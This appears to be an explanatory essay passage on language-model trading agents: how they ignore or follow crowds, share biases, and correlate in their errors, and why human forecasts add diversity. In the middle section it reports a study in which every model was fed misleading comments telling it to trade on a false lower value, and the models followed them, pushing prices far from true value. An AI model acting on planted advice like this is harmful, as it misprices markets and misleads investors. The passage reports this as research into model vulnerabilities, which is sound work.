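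Ignoring the crowd was often a mistake. In one version, the market maker suspects that most trades are uninformed and moves the price too slowly, so the price doesn't fully reflect the information in earlier trades. In one example, the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. Each net purchase multiplies the odds that the asset is worth 100 by about 2.3, so three make the odds 11.5 to 1. A good signal then raises the expected value to 96, and a bad one lowers it only to 83. Both are above the price, so the trader should buy either way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet used only its signal, valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, and would have sold in the second case. When Hansen and Lee added guidance on making optimal decisions, the models followed the crowd in 47 percent of decisions, and only when doing so was profitable.

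Traders who rely on private signals act differently from one another only if their signals differ. In this experiment, each trader draws a separate signal. If a thousand investors' models process the same earnings report, they will trade in the same direction even if each ignores what the others do. The models also share associations unrelated to finance. When Hansen and Lee made red the good signal and green the bad one, the share of decisions that followed the signals fell from 99 to 51 percent, and in 25 percent of decisions the models traded in the opposite direction from the signal.

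Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested what happens when the shared information is wrong. They simulated a share whose true value jumps from 100 to 120 and then drops to 90. In each simulation, models from one family traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. The higher the proportion of models among the traders, the more closely the price followed the true value. The researchers then gave every model the same eight comments each round, all claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only models trading, the price now strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as it did with only random traders.

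The comments also included an instruction to trade on the lower estimate, so this experiment tests whether models accept bad advice, not whether they misread trends. It does show that models that agree correct a mispricing quickly when their information is right and create one when it is wrong.

The claim that better models are riskier is based on a separate experiment. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, removed the part of each response explained by the gap between price and value, and correlated the rest. Pairs of more capable models had higher correlations, but pairs from the same company did not. The evidence is weaker than the reported statistics imply, because the 21 pairs come from only seven models and one unusual model affects six pairs. Ross and colleagues estimate that the shared part is about half of a single model's variance, so by the formula no number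 of such models would be worth more than about two independent ones.

### Pooling models or adding people

These results give little reason to expect much variety from buying forecasts from several companies. When Ouyang and Sui ran markets with two models in equal numbers, overpricing in some pairs fell between the levels each model produced alone, but other pairs were as overpriced as the worse model's own markets. A less bubble-prone model does not reliably restrain a more bubble-prone one. Similarly, Gemini 3 Flash began to follow the trend among Qwen3-14B agents.

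Adding people's forecasts to those of similar models can reduce error more than adding further models, even when the people are less accurate. Suppose ten models each have an error variance of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.7, so their average has a variance of 0.73. An unlimited number of further models would lower it only to 0.70. Adding one person whose error variance is 2, and whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with each model's, would lower it to 0.64 with the best weights, about 80 percent on the models and 20 percent on the person. Ten such people, whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another, would lower it to 0.45.

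The gain from including a person's forecast depends on that person's errors differing from the models' errors. If the correlation between the person's errors and each model's were 0.5 instead of 0.2, the best weight on the person's forecast would be close to zero. Someone who asks a chatbot before forecasting may raise this correlation without noticing.

Spiro tested whether Metaculus forecasters moved toward the models' forecasts after ChatGPT's release, using 179 questions that were open both before and after it. They did, but they also moved toward the truth, and once he accounted for that, the shift toward the models was too small to distinguish from zero. He estimates that people closed 2 percent of the gap to the models' forecasts over about three months, and the data are compatible with anything up to 7 percent. Metaculus forecasters are more accurate than the models and have little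 reason to copy them, so the result is weak evidence about investors who find a chatbot more convincing than their own judgment.
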